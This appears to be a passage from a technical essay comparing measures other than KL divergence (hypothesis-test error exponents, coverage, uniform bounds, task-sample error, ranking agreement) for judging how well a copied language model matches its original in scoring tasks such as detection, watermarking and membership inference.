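KL divergence measures closeness only on the original model's output, so it suits few scoring tasks. Five other measures may suit them better: the error rate of a likelihood-ratio test, the coverage profile, a limit on the error for every possible text, the error on the texts the task will score, and agreement on how texts rank.

### Tests run with slightly wrong probabilities

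A likelihood-ratio test becomes more reliable with more data. For independent observations, each of its error rates falls roughly as

error rate ≈ e^(−nE),

where n is the number of observations and E is the error exponent. With E = 0.35, 20 observations give an error rate of about 0.0009, and 40 give less than one in a million.

Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021), in *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, calculated how much E can fall when the tester's probabilities are slightly wrong. The tester uses two fixed distributions, P̂₀ and P̂₁. The data really come from P₀ or P₁, which can be any distributions that satisfy

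KL(P̂₀‖P₀) ≤ r and KL(P̂₁‖P₁) ≤ r.

For small r, the worst exponent for data from P₀ is about

E₀ − √(θ₀ × r),

where E₀ is the exponent if the tester's probabilities are right. The sensitivity θ₀ is twice the variance, under P̂₀, of Q(x)/P̂₀(x), and Q is the mix of outcomes through which the test most often goes wrong.

Their example uses two coins, which the tester believes land heads 10% and 80% of the time. If the tester picks the coin that makes the tosses more likely, they choose the 80% coin whenever more than 42% of the tosses are heads. The sensitivity for the 10% coin is then 2 × (0.42 − 0.10)² / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.27. The table compares the formula with an exact calculation for the 10% coin.

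| Radius r, nats | Worst true chance of heads | Exponent from the formula | Exact exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 0.0001 | 10.4% | 0.332 | 0.333 |
| 0.001 | 11.4% | 0.300 | 0.302 |
| 0.01 | 14.8% | 0.197 | 0.215 |

Because of the square root, reducing the divergence a hundredfold reduces the loss only about tenfold. At r = 0.01, the error rate after 50 tosses is about 700 times what the tester expects.

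Using the wrong probabilities causes only about half of this loss. The rest arises because a coin that lands heads 14.8% of the time is harder to tell from the 80% coin. A tester who knew its true rate would move the cut-off to 46% heads, and the exponent would still fall from 0.347 to 0.279. With the wrong probabilities it falls to 0.215.

For a copied model, the copy is the fixed distribution and the original may vary around it. The theorem therefore limits KL(copy‖original), the reverse of the usual measure of learning. For the coins at r = 0.01, the two directions are nearly equal, at 0.010 and 0.011 nats. For language models they can differ greatly, as in the earlier example where one was infinite and the other about one millionth.

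Rare outcomes also make a test much more sensitive. Suppose the tester believes one coin lands heads once in a million tosses and the other is fair. A radius of 0.0001 nats allows the first coin to land heads about 106 times in a million, which lowers the test's exponent from 0.494 to 0.260. This is a 47% loss, compared with 4% for the 10% coin at the same radius. Language models give very small probabilities to most of their vocabulary, so they are probably closer to the one-in-a-million coin.

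The theorem assumes independent observations, but the tokens in a text are not independent. It could apply to a collection of documents from one source if each document counts as a single observation, though the sensitivity could then be very large.

More data can even make the verdict worse. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas also studied tests that keep collecting data until the evidence is strong enough. If data from P₀ are on average more probable under P̂₁ than under P̂₀, the error rate approaches 100% as the tester demands stronger evidence. Suppose someone uses a copy to decide whether the original or a rival wrote some texts, and has the rival's exact probabilities. For independent texts by the original, this failure occurs when

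KL(original‖copy) > KL(original‖rival).

The usual KL divergence is the right measure here because the texts come from the original model. In *Soft Covering via Hypothesis Testing*, Merhav (2026) derives error exponents for a related test that assumes the wrong model of a communication channel.

### The coverage profile

The coverage profile counts how often the copy's probability is far too low:

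Cov_N = share of the original's texts with P(x)/Q(x) ≥ N,

where P is the original and Q the copy. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, introduced it to predict whether a model can find a good answer when it is allowed N attempts. If the original gives a good answer a probability of 0.1 and the copy gives it a thousand times less, the copy will need around 10,000 attempts to produce it.

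On the original's texts, KL divergence is the mean of the log-ratio error and coverage describes its upper tail. The mean limits the tail:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e), for N above e.

With a KL divergence of 10 nats and N = e²¹ (about 1.3 billion), the limit is 10/20, so the copy could give up to half of the original's output at least 1.3 billion times too little probability. A copy can come close to this limit. If it gives half of the original's output e²¹ times too little probability and the other half about twice as much as it should, the KL divergence is 10.15 nats.

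But another copy with a divergence of 10 nats can be far better. In the earlier example of small errors spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the log-ratio error has a mean of 10 nats and a standard deviation of about 4.5, so only about 0.7% of texts have an error above 21 nats.

Chen and colleagues tested coverage on small transformers that had to write a path through a network from a start point to a target. Each network had eight intermediate layers. Two of these layers each had two usable points, so there were four valid paths, but the training data contained only one for each network. This path followed a rule based on odd and even numbers in 90% of the networks and the opposite rule in the other 10%. Telling the two kinds of network apart was possible in principle but too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning.

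The KL divergence kept improving during fine-tuning. Coverage improved at first and then got worse, as the model assigned less probability to the rarer kind of network. Chen and colleagues compared how well the two measures predicted the model's chance of success in N attempts. Both did about equally well for small N, but coverage was the better predictor for large N.

A simplified version shows how the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the model can't tell the networks apart and divides its probability between the two paths that the rules would pick:

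| Probability of the common rule's path | KL divergence, nats | Cov₅ | Success within 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 10% | 94% |

Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 halves the KL divergence, but the right path then has a probability of only 0.1 in the rarer networks, so five attempts will often miss it.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used networks with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, while coverage did not change. The task's design helps explain this. In 5% of the networks, half the layers offered a choice, and the correct path followed a rule that the model couldn't learn. A model that guesses at each choice gives the correct path a probability of 1/16 with 8 layers and 1/4,096 with 24. These networks therefore add 0.14 nats to the KL divergence with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24,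 but they add 5% to Cov₁₀ in both cases.

Chen and colleagues also prove that coverage can depend little or not at all on text length when ordinary training has enough data and the learner can represent the original exactly. This may not hold for a student model too small to match its teacher. If the student's errors average 0.01 nats per token and are spread evenly, the share of texts to which it gives a probability at least e⁵ (about 150) times too low rises from 0.2% at 100 tokens to 87% at 1,000.

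Coverage misses two kinds of error that matter for scoring. It is measured only on texts drawn from the original, so it can be almost perfect for a copy that is wrong about every human essay. It also does not penalize probabilities that are too high, which make a rival's text look like the original's. Chen and colleagues designed coverage for generating answers, where neither kind of error matters.

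### A limit on every error

The strongest measure is a uniform bound:

|log P(x) − log Q(x)| ≤ ε for every text x.

With ε = 0.5, the copy gives no text a probability more than 1.65 times too low or too high. Replacing the original with the copy therefore changes any likelihood ratio by at most the same factor, so a test's result can change only if its log-ratio was within 0.5 nats of the threshold. The KL divergence between the two models is also at most 0.5 nats in both directions.

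This would be enough for all four uses. It would even preserve most of the evidence for membership inference in a 200-token document. A single exposure in Banaei and colleagues' experiment raised the log-likelihood by 0.022 nats per token, which is 4.4 nats over 200 tokens. It would fail to preserve only scores that use a model's raw logits, such as the weighted endogenous reward.

Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, use a similar condition:

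(1 − Δ) × P(x) ≤ Q(x) ≤ (1 + Δ) × P(x) for every text x.

They show that the condition makes ordinary log loss a reliable way to choose between two models. If at least one model meets it, the one with the lower loss is at most slightly farther from the original in total variation distance than the other. To compare the distances to within 0.1, Δ has to be on the order of 0.01. For a 200-token text, that allows an error of only about 0.00005 nats per token if the errors all have the same sign.

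A uniform bound is hard to achieve and even harder to verify. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens, so testing can find violations but can't prove there are none. In the simplified language models that Chen and colleagues analyse, the largest possible log-ratio error grows in proportion to the text's length. Stolen weights satisfy the bound when run with the service's own instructions and settings, but a model trained on text alone isn't guaranteed to.

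### Errors on the texts the task will score

It is more practical to measure the errors on a sample of the texts that matter. Write e(x) for the log-ratio error of text x. For n texts from the task, the mean and variance of the error are

m = (1/n) Σ e(xᵢ) and s² = (1/n) Σ (e(xᵢ) − m)².

The variance of a copy's errors is often more important than their mean. Suppose the errors on four essays are 29, 30, 30 and 31 nats. The mean is large, but the copy can reverse the order of two essays only if the original's log-likelihoods for them are within 2 nats. If the errors are −20, 0, 0 and 20, the mean is zero, but the copy can reverse essays that are almost 40 nats apart. For detection, the tester needs separate means for human and machine text.

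A copy's errors can differ systematically between kinds of text. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a GPT-2-sized model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated it as the original. They sampled a million sequences from it, trained several new models on them, and compared the probabilities that the original and the new models assigned to 500,000 further sequences.

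The copies gave the original's sequences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sequences. They gave too much probability to sequences that the researchers had deliberately garbled. More training data reduced the underestimate but did not eliminate it. These were small, old models, but copying was easy because most copies had the same architecture as the original. An average over the original's sequences would not have shown the overestimate on garbled ones.

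LeBrun and colleagues also found that one copy's error on its own training sequences fell almost to zero after about five passes through the data, while its error on new sequences did not. Someone who tests a copy only on the sequences it was trained on could therefore conclude that it is nearly perfect.

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares models by their log-likelihoods on one fixed collection of texts, and derives the approximation

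2 × KL ≈ variance of the difference between the two log-likelihoods.

In the earlier 1,000-token example, the standard deviation of 4.5 gives a variance of about 20, twice the KL divergence of 10 nats. The approximation drops higher-order terms, so it is reliable only for small differences. When it fails, the variance is more useful than the KL divergence for a scoring task if the collection resembles the texts to be scored.

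This measure depends on the sample, so errors on this year's school essays may not predict errors on next year's, or on essays by students trying to avoid detection. An average can also hide a few very large errors. One way to limit this problem is to use a bounded measure, such as the share of verdicts that change when the copy replaces the original. A sample of 1,000 texts gives that share to within about three percentage points, however large the individual errors are.

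### Keeping the order

For AUROC, only the order of the scores matters. A suitable measure is

A = share of pairs that the copy's scores put in the same order as the original's,

where each pair contains one positive and one negative case. Each pair that changes order changes the AUROC by at most one pair's worth, so the two AUROCs differ by at most 1 − A. If the original has an AUROC of 0.92 and the copy reverses 3% of the pairs, the copy's AUROC is between 0.89 and 0.95.

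The order can survive large errors in the probabilities. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas give a case where a test with two wrong distributions can still be as good as the best possible test. This happens when the tester's distributions are both blends of the true ones, proportional to

P₀(x)^(1−a) × P₁(x)^a,

with a different value of a for each. The tester's log-likelihood ratio is then a constant multiple of the true one plus another constant. If the multiple is positive, every text keeps its place, and the tester only has to find the right threshold.

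For the implicit reward, the pairs that matter are answers to the same prompt, and their order has to hold after subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood for each answer.

A copy can rank texts in the same order as the original and still need a different threshold. If the original scores a machine text at −2.4 and a human text at −3.2, a threshold of −2.8 separates them. A copy that scores them at −5 and −9 keeps the order, but the same threshold would flag neither as machine-written. The tester would need texts from known sources to set a new threshold. Closer agreement with the original also doesn't guarantee more accurate detection. In Bao and colleagues' Glimpse experiment, one detector did better with distorted probabilities than with the real ones.

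### What a copier or an auditor can measure

Someone who copies a model normally has the copy's weights, as does an auditor who examines the copy with its owner's help. Their access to the original then determines what they can measure.

Someone who has only samples of the original's text can calculate the copy's log loss on them, which gives a very loose upper limit on the copy's KL divergence from the original. The difference in loss between two copies is more useful because the original's entropy cancels out, leaving an estimate of the difference between their KL divergences.

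Aiyer and colleagues prove that no method can make even this comparison reliably in every case. Their example uses two models that agree on nearly everything but swap the probabilities of two rare texts. Suppose one text has a probability of 0.001 under the first model and a probability e¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller under the second, and the other has these probabilities reversed. If the first model is identical to the original, the second has a KL divergence of about 1 nat. A sample of 100 texts will miss both about 90% of the time, and then the two models look the same. The same problem occurs at any fixed sample size if the texts are rare enough and the ratio is large enough.

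Given two copies of a model, samples are enough to pick one whose total variation distance from the original is at most about three times the other's. Aiyer and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a smaller factor.

Coverage is hard to compare because it jumps at the threshold. Cov₁₀ counts a text whose probability is 10 times too low, but not one whose probability is 9.99 times too low. Aiyer and colleagues prove that coverage can be compared if no ratio is close to the threshold and every text the original can write has at least some minimum probability. With N = 10, no ratio between 9 and 11, and a minimum probability of 0.001, their guarantee needs about four million samples. The guarantee is useless for long texts, because their probabilities are far smaller.

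Chen and colleagues get around this with a tournament between candidate copies. They compare each candidate with every rival, counting how many of the original's texts the rival makes at least N times more probable than the candidate does. They choose the candidate whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the path-finding experiment, this picked versions of the model that did better over many attempts than the version with the lowest KL divergence. The guarantee is looser than a direct comparison because, with N = 10,000, it compares the winner's coverage at a ratio of a million with the best candidate's coverage at a ratio of 100.

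An auditor who has only text from both models, without probabilities, can estimate the KL divergence in both directions by compression, as *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes. The method fits one compressor to each model's texts, then uses both compressors on new texts from each model. The divergence is estimated by how much longer a model's texts are when compressed with the compressor fitted to the other model. This estimate reflects only differences that the compressors can learn.

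If the original's service returns token probabilities, a copier or auditor can estimate the KL divergence by averaging log-ratio errors, but the estimate can be noisy. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the log-ratio error is 0.12 for "yes" and −0.69 for "no". The true divergence is 0.037 nats, but an estimate from ten answers typically misses by about 0.08 and is negative about a quarter of the time.

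*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces this noise by replacing the sampled token's log-ratio at each position with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then adding these up along the text. In the yes-or-no example, this gives 0.037 every time. The estimate is still right on average and never noisier than the simple one. It needs the probability of every next token, so a service that lists only the top few isn't enough. It also can't reveal errors that occur only after openings the original model almost never produces.

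Some services may give probabilities only for text they have just generated. This is enough to estimate the KL divergence and coverage, but not the errors on a human essay or a candidate training document. Measuring those errors requires the service to score text that the user supplies.

An auditor with the original's weights doesn't face these restrictions. The auditor can also search for the texts on which the copy is most wrong, although failing to find a large error doesn't prove that there is none.

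| Measure | Samples of the original's text | Token probabilities for any supplied text | Original's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the copy's test | Yes, with texts from the other source | Yes, with texts from the other source | Yes, with texts from the other source |
| KL divergence | A loose upper limit, and usually which copy is closer | Yes, by sampling | Yes, by sampling |
| Coverage profile | A rough choice between copies | Yes, by sampling | Yes, by sampling |
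| Uniform bound | No | Can find violations | Can search for violations |
| Error on the task's texts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement on order | No | Yes | Yes |

The first row matters to someone who wants a working tool rather than a replica. Anyone with a set of known human and machine texts can measure a detector's AUROC directly, whatever the original model's probabilities are.

### Matching the measure to the use

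The table includes two uses that don't involve outside texts, compression and repeated attempts at a problem, for comparison.

| Use | Source of the texts scored | Quantity needed | What KL divergence covers | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing the original's output | The original | Average code length | Everything | None needed |
| Finding a good answer in many attempts | The original's good answers | Enough probability on each good answer | The average, not the tail | Coverage profile |
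| Detecting machine text in general | People and many models | A score that separates the two groups | Errors on the original's text only | AUROC on texts from known sources |
| Deciding which model wrote a text | The original and its rivals | Log-likelihood ratio between the candidates | Average error on the original's texts, not on the rivals' | Log-ratio error on texts from each candidate, compared with the gap between them |
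| Watermark check by counting tokens | Anyone | The key | Nothing relevant | Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate |
| Watermark check with entropy weights | The service and people | Rough entropy at each token | More than the task needs | Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate |
| Watermark check by likelihood ratio | Mainly the service | Next-token probabilities under the service's prompt and settings | Most of the need, if it is small at every token | Total variation distance at each token, under the same prompt and settings |
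| Membership inference | Candidate documents and similar ones from outside the training data | The rise in log-likelihood caused by training | Almost nothing | Variance of the log-ratio error between matched documents, compared with that rise |
| Implicit reward | Answers from another model, often one in training | Difference in reward between answers to the same prompt | Errors on the original's own answers only | Share of answer pairs that keep their order |
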